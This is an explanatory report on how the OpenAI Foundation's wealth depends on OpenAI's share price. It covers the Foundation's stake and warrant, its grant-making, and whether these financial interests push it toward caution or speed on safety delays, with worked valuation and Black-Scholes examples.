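# Financial dependence of the OpenAI Foundation on the company's valuation

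## What does the OpenAI Foundation own, and how much of its giving rests on OpenAI's share price?

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, nearly all of which are its stake in OpenAI. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. That mission could require a safety delay, in which the company loses money by holding back a model to reduce a risk. The Foundation can force such a delay, but it would lose more money than almost anyone else, because its wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Whether it has reason to use this power depends a good deal on exactly what it owns and how much of its charitable work would suffer if the shares fell.

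### Votes and money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research. It adopted its present structure on October 28, 2025, when it completed what it calls a recapitalization after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, legally OpenAI, Inc., took the name OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary, which builds and sells the models, became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' interests. OpenAI Group's public purpose is the Foundation's mission.

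The Foundation has voting control of OpenAI, meaning that it alone can appoint the company's directors. It also has about a quarter of the economic ownership, which is the right to a share of the company's profits and value. Most companies don't separate voting control from economic ownership in this way. In a company with a single class of stock, somebody who buys 26% of the shares gets 26% of both.

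The Foundation's power over the company comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state let the recapitalization go ahead, sets out the rights attached to these shares. While the Foundation holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or its main assets, to issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for acquisitions, to create other shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt a release. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and it must give the Attorney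 General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

The Foundation's control over the company has two weaknesses. It has the exclusive power to appoint the company's directors but not the exclusive power to remove them, a distinction that Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, draws in its *November update*. The two boards are also mostly the same people. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (January 2026) counted only one Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The recapitalization terms called for a second such director within a year.

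The Class N arrangement does not depend on how many ordinary shares the Foundation has. The Foundation could own 2% of the company and still appoint every director. Its financial dependence comes from its financial stake, which is a separate holding.

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company in ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors held the other 47%. All of them hold the same type of stock, which gains value in proportion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

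OpenAI presents the link between the charity's wealth and the company's success as the point of the design. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote on the day of the closing that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and that the nonprofit will use this wealth for philanthropy (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). If the company loses value, the stake will also be worth less, leaving the nonprofit with less to give.

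### What the stake is worth

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion at closing, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. In a joint statement quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*, Microsoft valued its 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies the same total.

On December 31, 2025, the OpenAI Foundation had about $140.2 billion in equity and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, evidently the warrant. These figures come from its 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and reported on December 1, 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the story at length. The two items add up to the $167 billion total, so any cash the Foundation had on that date was too small to affect the rounded figure. A year earlier, it had total assets of $14.7 million and net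 assets of $14.0 million, according to its 2024 return.

The size of the Foundation's stake is less clear for 2026. In March OpenAI announced a funding round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. When a company sells new shares, existing holders' percentages shrink. If the $852 billion includes the new money, the new investors should own 122/852 of the company, about 14%, and the Foundation's 26% should fall to 26% × 730/852, or 22.3%, worth $190 billion. But *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an unofficial website that reproduces what it presents as OpenAI's shareholder list from April, puts the Foundation at 25.8%, worth $220 billion, and Microsoft at 26.79%, barely below its October stake.

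Both numbers could be correct. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) describes the $122 billion as committed capital, and investors may not have received shares for money they had yet to pay. Alternatively, the percentages at closing may already have counted some shares that the company had promised but not issued. The leaked table is a weak source and OpenAI's own page still gives the closing figure, so a range is the best available answer. The difference between the two numbers also explains why one estimate of the stake can be just under $200 billion and another well above it when both start from the same $852 billion.

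The price has since changed again. On November 6, 2026, investors wired the company $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's share | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 (closing) | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
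| December 31, 2025 (tax filing) | about $540 billion, if the share was still 26% | 26% | $140 billion |
| March 2026 round, leaked percentage | $852 billion | 25.8% | $220 billion |
| March 2026 round, full dilution | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 round | $1.25 trillion | 22.3% to 25.8% | about $280 to $320 billion |

These figures are based on what a few large investors agreed to pay in a private deal, scaled up to the whole company, rather than on a market price like that of a listed share. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. A quarter share of that $300 billion difference is $75 billion, more than 5,000 times the Foundation's entire assets at the start of 2025.

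 Put more simply, it is three times the largest charitable pledge the Foundation has ever made.

### What the Foundation gives away

The Foundation's giving so far is tiny next to these sums. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, roughly 0.025 percent of what it owned at the end of that year. Nearly all of this was probably the $40.5 million batch of grants to community nonprofits that it announced that December. Even so, the 2025 total was well above the $7.6 million it gave in grants in 2024. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that the nonprofit's spending had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up the for-profit business.

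In March 2026 the Foundation promised a much larger sum, $1 billion. Beaty says the money would go out "over the next year", while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes a plan for the calendar year. By June the Foundation had assigned about half of it to programs. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists $250 million for work on AI's economic effects, more than $130 million for AI resilience (protecting society from the risks of advanced AI), $100 million for life sciences with a focus on Alzheimer's disease, and about $60 million for community groups. In early December the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months but had paid out only several hundred million dollars.

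At the recapitalization, Taylor announced that the Foundation would make an initial $25 billion commitment to two causes, curing diseases and AI resilience, but gave no timetable. At the 2026 pace, spending that amount would take 25 years. US tax law doesn't require the Foundation to spend it faster, because it is not a private foundation and so has no minimum payout.

Staffing seems to limit the Foundation's giving at the moment more than wealth does. In June it was still searching for an executive director and had only recently hired its program heads. It gave away $7.6 million two years ago, so it can't sensibly give away $10 billion now, whatever its shares are worth.

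Grants are also only part of the Foundation's purpose. It could still be doing its job if it kept the company safe and gave away nothing. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told Beaty that people tend to look at the money, but that whether the product serves humanity matters just as much.

### Turning shares into grants

A charity can't pay a laboratory's salaries with stock in a private company. Owners usually get cash without selling shares by collecting dividends, but OpenAI has no profits to distribute. It lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in JBizNews' *OpenAI Lost Nearly $39 Billion Last Year*. Radar Digital, citing the Financial Times and The Information, reports an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone and a projected cash burn of $45 billion for the year.

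The Foundation can instead sell shares to private investors, borrow against them, or give them to its grantees, who would then have the same problem. The company can also donate cash.

It is unclear which of these paid for the grants. The Foundation started 2025 with $14 million and awarded $41 million, so either it received at least $27 million during the year or some of the grants were still unpaid at the end of it. The several hundred million dollars of 2026 must have come from a larger source, which OpenAI does not appear to have named. The Foundation could in principle have sold shares privately, since *Leaked Cap Table* describes a sale in which employees found buyers for about $6.6 billion of existing stock at the $500 billion valuation. A gift from the company is equally possible. The memorandum with California requires the company to support the Foundation free of charge, but the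 support it lists is staff, research, models and operational help, not cash.

The source of the Foundation's cash may make little difference to its dependence on OpenAI, because either way its grants rely on people being willing to put money into the company. If the Foundation sold shares, investors paid for the grants. If the company donated the cash, it did so while spending far more than it earned, and it has to make up the difference from investors and lenders.

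A public offering would make the shares much easier to sell, because they would have a daily price and many buyers. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for a US listing, and had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The company had expected to list in 2026. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It has also had trouble raising private money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it had cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and extended the deadline, with about $11 billion in hand.

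### If the share price halved

This example assumes that the Foundation's shares are worth $300 billion today, a round figure within the range above, and that the share price then falls by 50%. It excludes the warrant.

The endowment drops to $150 billion. The loss is six times the $25 billion pledge, or 150 years of grants at the 2026 rate.

Halving OpenAI's share price would barely affect this year's grants. If the $1 billion comes from cash already in the bank or from the company, nothing changes unless the company itself runs short of money. If the Foundation has to sell shares to fund the grants, it must sell 0.67% of its holding instead of 0.33%, and the board probably wouldn't cancel a grant over that difference.

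The Foundation could also still cover its pledge on paper, though the pledge would rise from 8% of the endowment to 17%. The Foundation's shares would be worth less than $25 billion only if the company's value fell by about 92%, to roughly $100 billion. Actually raising $25 billion would be harder, since OpenAI has struggled to raise $20 billion for itself before any such fall. But the pledge has no timetable, so the Foundation could wait five years for a better share price without breaking any promise it has made.

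The Foundation's giving currently depends little on OpenAI's share price because the Foundation spends so little of what it has. That would change if it grew into the kind of charity its assets would allow. If it eventually spent 4% of its endowment each year, an illustrative rate that nobody has announced as a plan, it would spend $12 billion a year from an endowment of $300 billion. Halving the endowment would reduce that to $6 billion. The lost $6 billion a year is more than a hundred times what the Foundation gave in 2025, and the cuts would fall on programs that do not exist yet.

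The Foundation has almost nothing to draw on besides its stake in OpenAI. It is a nearly pure example of a single-company endowment, a charitable fund held mostly in the shares of one company. Outside donors gave the nonprofit $4,433 in 2024.

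## Does owning shares in OpenAI give the Foundation reason for caution or for speed?

OpenAI and its critics agree that the Foundation gains when the company grows. OpenAI considers this a strength of the design, while the critics think it gives the Foundation a reason to be lenient with the company it oversees. The warrant gives the Foundation a further incentive to favor growth, in addition to the one from its ordinary shares.

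### The alignment claim

Taylor wrote that the company's new legal form "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". OpenAI describes the ordinary stock as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". It gives much the same reason for having nearly the same people on both boards.

With a quarter of the company's value at stake, the Foundation has more reason to watch for bad management than it would if it held only voting rights. If safe products also sell better, it can serve its mission and its finances together. But in that case the company's managers already have a reason to act safely. The Foundation's veto matters when safety and profit conflict, and then its shares give it a financial reason to favor profit.

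Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation and the company are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition of more than 60 organizations, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer" on the desk of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, welcomed the mission-only clause because it recognized "the inherent conflicts between the interests of shareholders and the public" on safety decisions.

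Some of this criticism concerns the directors shared by the Foundation and the company more than the Foundation's shares. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation in early 2026 that it is hard to see how directors who sit on both boards could oversee themselves. Separate boards would help with that, but the Foundation would still have the same financial interest in the company.

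### Why a shareholder might want caution

Even an owner who cared only about money would want OpenAI to avoid some risks. Accidents lead to lawsuits, and any damages reduce the company's value. Ebrahim notes that OpenAI already faces suits alleging wrongful death, assisted suicide and psychological manipulation. A bad enough failure could also drive away business customers or lead governments to restrict the product. The Foundation also faces a legal risk of its own. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general can intervene if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release.

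The Foundation also expects to hold its shares for a long time. An employee who sells next year can profit from a rushed release whose problems appear in 2030. The Foundation will probably still own most of its stake then, so it has more reason than most of OpenAI's shareholders to worry about damage that takes years to appear.

These reasons are real, but they cover only harm that lowers the company's value. A shareholder can lose at most the value of its shares. If an accident bankrupts OpenAI, the Foundation loses the same amount whether the damage to everyone else is $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

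### What a six-week delay costs

A rough calculation of how much caution the shares can justify starts with a stake of $200 billion, a round figure near the lower estimate for March 2026, and assumes it grows by 16.6% a year. At that rate, the share price would rise tenfold in 15 years, which is the warrant's threshold.

Suppose OpenAI delays a model by six weeks and never makes up the time. At every later date, its shares are worth what they would otherwise have been worth six weeks earlier. The Foundation loses

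1 − 1.166^(−6/52) = 1.76%

of its stake, or about $3.5 billion. That is three and a half years of grants at the 2026 rate.

In return, the delay makes it less likely that some disaster wipes out the shares. Let *p* be the chance of that disaster without the delay and *r* the amount by which the delay reduces it. For the Foundation's finances alone, the delay pays if

(1 − *p* + *r*) × (1 − 0.0176) > 1 − *p*

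For an owner interested only in money, whose shares are worth $200 billion, a six-week delay that costs $3.5 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that OpenAI is destroyed by about 1.8 percentage points. The threshold is 1.76 points if the delay removes the danger completely, and slightly lower if the danger is larger and the delay removes only part of it (1.6 points when the initial chance is 10%). The owner would refuse to wait six weeks to eliminate a 1% chance of destruction, because avoiding that risk is worth only $2 billion (1% of $200 billion).

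The less an accident would lower the share price, the more a delay has to reduce the accident's probability to be financially worthwhile. If an accident would cut the share price by a fifth, the delay has to make it about nine percentage points less likely.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on the growth rate. The Foundation's shares more than doubled in value between October 2025 and November 2026, and at 100% a year the same delay would cost 7.7%. But the shares won't double every year for 15 years. An owner loses the growth in the last six weeks before it sells, so someone selling next year should use a high rate and someone selling in 2040 a much lower one. This is another reason a long holding period favors caution.

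The cost of a delay also depends on whether customers wait or leave. Suppose a six-week delay postpones $5 billion of sales but loses none of them, and the company then returns to its old path. Even if every dollar of those sales is profit, the delay costs the company about $88 million at the same 16.6% rate, and the Foundation's quarter of that is $22 million. If customers instead switch to a rival permanently, the cost is far higher than in the first calculation.

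| Effect of the six-week delay | Cost to a $200 billion stake | Cut needed in the chance of losing the whole stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion of sales arrive late, then the company catches up | $22 million (0.01%) | about 0.01 percentage points |
| Growth falls six weeks behind for good | $3.5 billion (1.8%) | about 1.8 percentage points |
| The same, and a rival permanently takes 5% of the company's value | $13.3 billion (6.7%) | about 6.7 percentage points |

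A short delay to one release probably resembles the first row. In that case, a shareholder should accept the delay to avoid a 1-in-9,000 chance of ruin, so the Foundation's finances hardly conflict with its safety role. A pause in training is more like the second row, since each model helps the company build the next one. In a close race, the third row is the main concern. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), predicts that companies without mission-minded overseers "will rush to seize profitable opportunities" that more cautious ones give up.

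### Harm that falls on other people

None of these figures includes the losses of anyone outside the company. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, built a simple model of this problem. A company chooses between a "clean" action and a "dirty" one that earns more but damages people who own no shares. Each shareholder puts some weight between 0 and 1 on that damage, and votes for the clean action only if

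weight > (profit given up) ÷ (damage avoided)

In the paper's example, the dirty action earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution, while the clean one earns $100 and causes none. A shareholder votes for the clean action only if they put a weight of more than 5/6 on the pollution. Somebody who cares only about money gives it a weight of zero and always votes for the dirty action.

The six-week delay fits this model. If $200 billion is a quarter of the company, the delay costs shareholders about $14 billion in total. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that it removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would destroy OpenAI and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage avoided is $20 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for the world as a whole. But the Foundation, as a shareholder, would lose $3.5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.2 billion. It would choose to wait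 only if it put a weight of about two-thirds on other people's losses. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the delay would be worth ten times as much to the public, but its value to the endowment wouldn't change.

Competition can also weaken the public's side of this argument. Hart and Zingales consider a clean company that loses its whole market to a dirty rival, which may then do more damage than the first company would have. They leave open what the clean company's shareholders should choose. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model during those six weeks, OpenAI's delay protects people much less than the $20 billion suggests.

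The Foundation is not supposed to behave like an ordinary shareholder. Its mission in effect requires it to count other people's losses in full. Whether it should weigh the good it could do with $3.5 billion against those losses is a separate question. The practical worry is that the money influences its directors despite that mission.

### How a charity's money can influence its directors

Directors of a US charity can't take a share of its earnings, as Ebrahim points out, so a fall in OpenAI's share price need not cost them anything personally. (Not For Private Gain is less sure about some of them. It objects that OpenAI counts as independent certain directors who have ties to the company through other organizations.)

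The Foundation's directors could care a great deal about the value of its OpenAI shares. Its giving has grown quickly since 2025, and it has hired people to run programs that will need much more money. A director who has promised money to Alzheimer's researchers doesn't want to take it back. Running the country's largest charity also gives directors some prestige.

A sense of duty may matter more than either. Charity directors must look after the charity's assets, and a conscientious director could see a $3.5 billion loss as a failure to do so. Hart and Zingales think that many corporate boards wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize share value. A charity's board could make a similar mistake, even though the rules on charitable funds in most US states let managers consider an asset's special value to the charity's purposes.

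The evidence for all this is indirect. One piece comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. According to Fried and Reiter, these directors later used their power to obstruct Unilever as leverage to get money for recipients they favored. That fits the idea that people will bargain hard for money they can't keep if it goes to causes they like. But the directors, who had no endowment in Unilever shares to protect, also took a political stand that set off a fight in which Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value.

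*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. Directors can apparently take on an owner's outlook without owning any of the business. That outlook is good for running a business, but it is less reassuring in directors whose job includes stopping the business.

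OpenAI's own board offers suggestive evidence. The directors who fired Altman in November 2023 apparently had little or no equity in the company, and one of them said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission, as Fried and Reiter recount. At that time the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the equity, compared with 26% after the recapitalization. This evidence is limited because the nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above a cap, which might have been worth far more than the 2%, and because most of those directors have since left.

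### Mission drift

Even a board that ignores the share price at first might not continue to. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments under market pressure. The main mechanism they describe is a takeover. Using the numbers above, a clean company is worth $100 and a dirty one $150, so a buyer who plans to make the clean company dirty can offer $120 and still gain $30. Even small shareholders who dislike pollution accept, because one holder's decision won't settle the outcome and those who refuse may get a lower price later. The reverse takeover isn't profitable, because a buyer who pays $150 for the dirty company and cleans it up loses $50.

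Hart and Zingales acknowledge that this kind of takeover is now rare in the United States because of court decisions and "poison pills", which let boards block hostile buyers. They think some drift remains because boards and fund managers still believe they must maximize value. A buyer can't get control of OpenAI without the Foundation's consent. Hart and Zingales mention giving a large block of shares to a charitable foundation as one way for a founder to protect a company's values.

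The pressure at OpenAI comes from others who hold equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI guarded against outside shareholders but gave equity to those it most needed to keep, its engineers and Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. After the board fired Altman, about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. According to Board Agenda's summary of his article on the episode, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita concluded that even creative governance structures will struggle to contain the profit motive.

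A stock market listing would add to the pressure for speed. Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reports that OpenAI filed its draft paperwork a week after Anthropic, a rival AI company. Once the shares trade daily, the Foundation's directors will be able to see what a safety delay costs on the day they announce it, but they won't be able to see any accident it prevented.

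Fried and Reiter accept that drift can happen but warn that overseers with no money at stake can also intervene too much. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors announced that the company would stop its Israeli licensee from selling its ice cream. Unilever responded by giving the licensee the right to sell it in Israel forever. At OpenAI, the attempt to remove Altman nearly destroyed the company and ended with Altman back in charge and several safety-minded researchers leaving to start competitors. In both cases the overseers hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

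On this view, a financial stake could be useful because it gives the Foundation a reason not to wreck the company by accident. But the evidence comes from only two companies, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter also concede that the OpenAI directors may have had reasons unrelated to safety. A $200 billion stake is far larger than this purpose requires, and it would discourage a sensible six-week delay as well as a reckless firing.

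## What does the warrant pay, and what does it encourage?

A warrant is a company's promise to let the holder buy new shares from it at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date, called the expiry. For example, a warrant might let its holder buy one share for $100 in 2040. If the share is then worth $130, the holder pays $100 and gains $30. If the share is worth $90, the holder lets the warrant lapse and gets nothing. The payoff can't fall below zero and has no upper limit.

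The strike price of the Foundation's warrant appears to be about ten times what an OpenAI share was worth in October 2025, so the warrant pays only if the share price rises above that level.

### The published terms

OpenAI has published few details about the warrant. It says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price exceeds that level at expiry. The 15 years from the closing end in October 2040. A tenfold rise by then requires growth of 16.6% a year, the same rate assumed earlier for the ordinary shares.

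Other descriptions are looser. Taylor wrote that the Foundation gains ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone", and Not For Private Gain describes a tenfold rise within 15 years. Under these descriptions, a brief spike in 2031 might be enough to trigger the warrant, which would reward speed much more. But OpenAI's fuller explanation refers to the price at expiry.

The biggest gap in what OpenAI has disclosed about the warrant is the number of shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out in October 2025 that OpenAI had not made the number public, and it was still undisclosed in June 2026. That month, Rolfes (2026) complained in *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analyst note from the data firm PitchBook, that investors therefore could not work out how far the warrant would reduce their percentage stakes. Rolfes expected OpenAI to leave the number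 out of its listing documents too. OpenAI also does not appear to have said how it will measure the price if the company is still private in 2040, whether one day's price or an average will count, or what happens to the warrant in a merger.

The warrant's test depends on the share price, not the company's total value. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so if it issued no new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth $5 trillion. But OpenAI keeps issuing shares, which raises the company value needed to reach the same share price. If the investors in the March 2026 round received all their shares, the share count rose by about 17%, and the company would need to be worth $5.8 trillion. If the count instead grew by 3% a year for the full 15 years, it would need to be worth $7.8 trillion.

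At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, a share was worth between 2.1 and 2.5 times its closing price, depending on how many shares the March investors have received. The price now has to grow by only 10% to 12% a year to reach the mark by October 2040.

### The payoff

Holders of warrants often don't pay the strike price in cash. The company keeps back enough shares to cover it and hands over the rest. OpenAI's description fits this method, though it doesn't confirm it. If the warrant covers *n* shares, the strike price is *K* and the share price at expiry is *P*, the Foundation receives

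*n* × (1 − *K*/*P*) shares if *P* is above *K*, and none otherwise

Suppose the warrant covers 10% of the company's shares, a made-up figure. If the share price ends at 20 times its starting level, *K*/*P* is 10/20, and the Foundation receives half of the 10%, or 5% of the company's shares. It receives nothing if the price ends at nine times its starting level.

| Share price in 2040, as a multiple of the start | Shares received | Worth of those shares | Worth of the 26% ordinary stake |
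|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | $1.17 trillion |
| 11 | 0.9% | $50 billion | $1.43 trillion |
| 20 | 5% | $500 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| 40 | 7.5% | $1.5 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The table assumes OpenAI issues no other new shares and ignores the slight dilution from the warrant itself. Even in the best case shown, the ordinary shares are worth more than three times as much as the warrant.

The payout would jump at the tenfold price if the contract set a low strike price and used the tenfold price only as a trigger. The Foundation would then get nothing at 9.9 times the starting price and nearly the full 10%, worth about $500 billion, at 10.1 times. That would give directors a very strong financial reason to push the price past the trigger. OpenAI says the payout grows with the excess over the set price, which suggests that it rises gradually, but only the contract itself could confirm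 that.

### What the $26.8 billion implies

The Foundation's 2025 tax filing lists $26.8 billion of share rights. If those rights are the warrant, a standard pricing formula can give an estimate of how many shares it covers.

The Black-Scholes formula, which economists published in 1973, gives the value today of a right to buy one share at a fixed price on a fixed date:

*C* = *S* × N(*d*₁) − *K* × e^(−*rT*) × N(*d*₂)

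*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2) × *T*] ÷ (*σ* × √*T*)

*d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ* × √*T*

*C* is the value of the right, *S* the share price today, *K* the strike price, *T* the number of years to expiry and *r* the yearly interest rate. The volatility, *σ* (sigma), measures how widely the share price swings in a typical year. N(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *x*, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. The first term is the value today of the share in the cases where the holder buys it. The second term is the cost today of paying the strike price in those cases.

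Set *S* to 1, *K* to 10, *T* to 15 and *r* to 4.5%. With a volatility of 60%, *d*₁ is 0.46 and *d*₂ is −1.86, so

*C* = 0.678 − 10 × 0.509 × 0.0313 = 0.52

A 15-year right to buy a share at ten times today's price is worth 52% of the share's current price. The right will probably expire worthless, but its value is high because a volatile price can rise a long way in 15 years, and the rare payoffs are huge.

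At the end of 2025 the company was worth about $540 billion, so $26.8 billion was about 5% of it. Dividing 5% by 0.52 gives rights over roughly 10% of the company's shares. This estimate depends heavily on the volatility used.

| Volatility | Value of a right over one share | Share of the company the warrant would cover | Chance that it pays anything | Average price multiple when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
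| 40% | 22% of the share price | 23% | 3.4% | 23 |
| 60% | 52% | 10% | 3.1% | 43 |
| 80% | 75% | 7% | 1.9% | 87 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the actual contract. The volatility is a guess because a private company has no daily share price from which to measure it. The formula also assumes constant volatility and interest rates, no dividends, and freely tradable shares. The Foundation's accountants may have used another method, or discounted the warrant because it is hard to sell. If they applied such a discount, the warrant covers more shares than the table suggests.

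The formula assumes that the shares grow on average at the interest rate, so the chances in the table are not forecasts, and anyone who expects OpenAI to do better would put them higher. The last column is a reason to be wary of the whole calculation, because at 60% volatility the warrant's value comes from futures in which the share price averages 43 times its current level and the company is worth more than $20 trillion.

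At the November 2026 share price, the same warrant would be worth roughly $60 billion to $75 billion if volatility is 60%.

### Why the warrant favors gambles

The warrant becomes more valuable as the share price becomes more volatile, even if the current price and its average growth stay the same. When volatility rises from 40% to 80%, the warrant's value more than triples, while its chance of paying anything falls by almost half. Wider swings push more of the possible prices toward zero, but the payoff can't fall below zero, and the few very high prices become much higher.

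A payoff of this shape, which finance researchers call convex, can encourage risk-taking. Suppose OpenAI can follow a steady plan that makes its share price exactly eight times the starting level in 2040, or a bold plan with an even chance of making it 16 times the starting level or zero. The average is the same, so an owner of ordinary shares who cares only about expected money has no preference. The warrant pays nothing under the steady plan, but under the bold plan it has an even chance of paying $300 billion if it covers 10% of the shares.

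Somebody who held only the warrant would choose the bold plan even if it had a 1% chance of working. The Foundation also has ordinary shares to lose. With a 26% stake and a warrant over 10%, it breaks even when the chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* × (26% × 16 + 10% × 6) = 26% × 8

which gives a *p* of 44%. On money alone, then, the Foundation would accept a 56% chance of ruin, where it would accept only 50% without the warrant. If the warrant covered 23% of the shares, it would accept 62%. The warrant gives the Foundation a real but moderate push toward gambling, and its size depends on the number that OpenAI hasn't published.

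This incentive applies to risks that come with a chance of greater success, such as betting the company on one gigantic training run. A risk with no such upside lowers the value of the warrant as well as the shares. If an accident destroyed OpenAI in 2031, for example, both would be worthless.

### Does a short delay matter to it?

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant's trigger rewards speed where the public might need caution, which could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The concern is reasonable, but the warrant adds little to the cost of a short delay.

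If OpenAI holds back a model for six weeks and catches up before October 2040, the delay does not reduce the warrant's payout. A bad quarter in 2027 does not affect the payout either. In this respect, the warrant gives the Foundation less reason to focus on short-term results than an investor who plans to sell soon after a stock market listing would have.

A six-week delay reduces the warrant's value if the company never makes up the lost time. On the assumptions used earlier for the ordinary shares, the delay lowers the share price by 1.76%. At 60% volatility, the warrant then loses about 2.3% of its $26.8 billion value, or $0.6 billion. The Foundation's ordinary shares, valued on the same date, lose $2.5 billion. The delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of ruin by about 1.76 percentage points counting only the ordinary shares, or by about 1.85 points counting the warrant as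 well (2 points at 40% volatility).

If the share price would end up close to the tenfold mark, a six-week delay could determine whether the warrant pays at all. The next table shows four paths for the share price, each delayed by six weeks, again with a warrant over 10% of the shares.

| Price multiple in 2040 without the delay | With the delay | Loss on the warrant | Loss on the ordinary shares |
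|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.85 | 0 | $20 billion |
| 10.1 | 9.92 | $5 billion (all of it) | $23 billion |
| 11 | 10.8 | $10 billion (20%) | $26 billion |
| 20 | 19.5 | $23 billion (5%) | $59 billion |

The delay can make the warrant worthless when the share price is just above the mark, but the warrant is worth little at that point. With a gradual contract, the warrant never loses more value when the share price falls than the same number of ordinary shares would. A warrant over 10% of the company can therefore increase the Foundation's loss from any fall by at most 10/26, or 38%.

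The incentive grows stronger as the warrant nears expiry. Assuming 60% volatility, a 1% fall in the share price would have cut the warrant's value by about 1.3% when OpenAI issued it. If one year remains and the price is nine times its starting level, the same fall would cut the value by 2.7%. With one month left, the loss would be nearly 10%, but the warrant would then be worth only about $14 billion.

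If the warrant's value depends on the price on a single date, a brief drop can also reduce it permanently. Suppose the price is 12 times its starting level in October 2040, and the Foundation halts a release that month. The price drops by 5% and recovers by Christmas. The ordinary shares have lost nothing, since the Foundation didn't sell them, but the warrant has permanently lost $30 billion. Around the measurement date, the warrant, unlike the ordinary shares, would give the Foundation a reason to avoid bad news. If OpenAI's contract uses an average price over a year or so, this problem mostly disappears.

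### Do options make executives take more risk?

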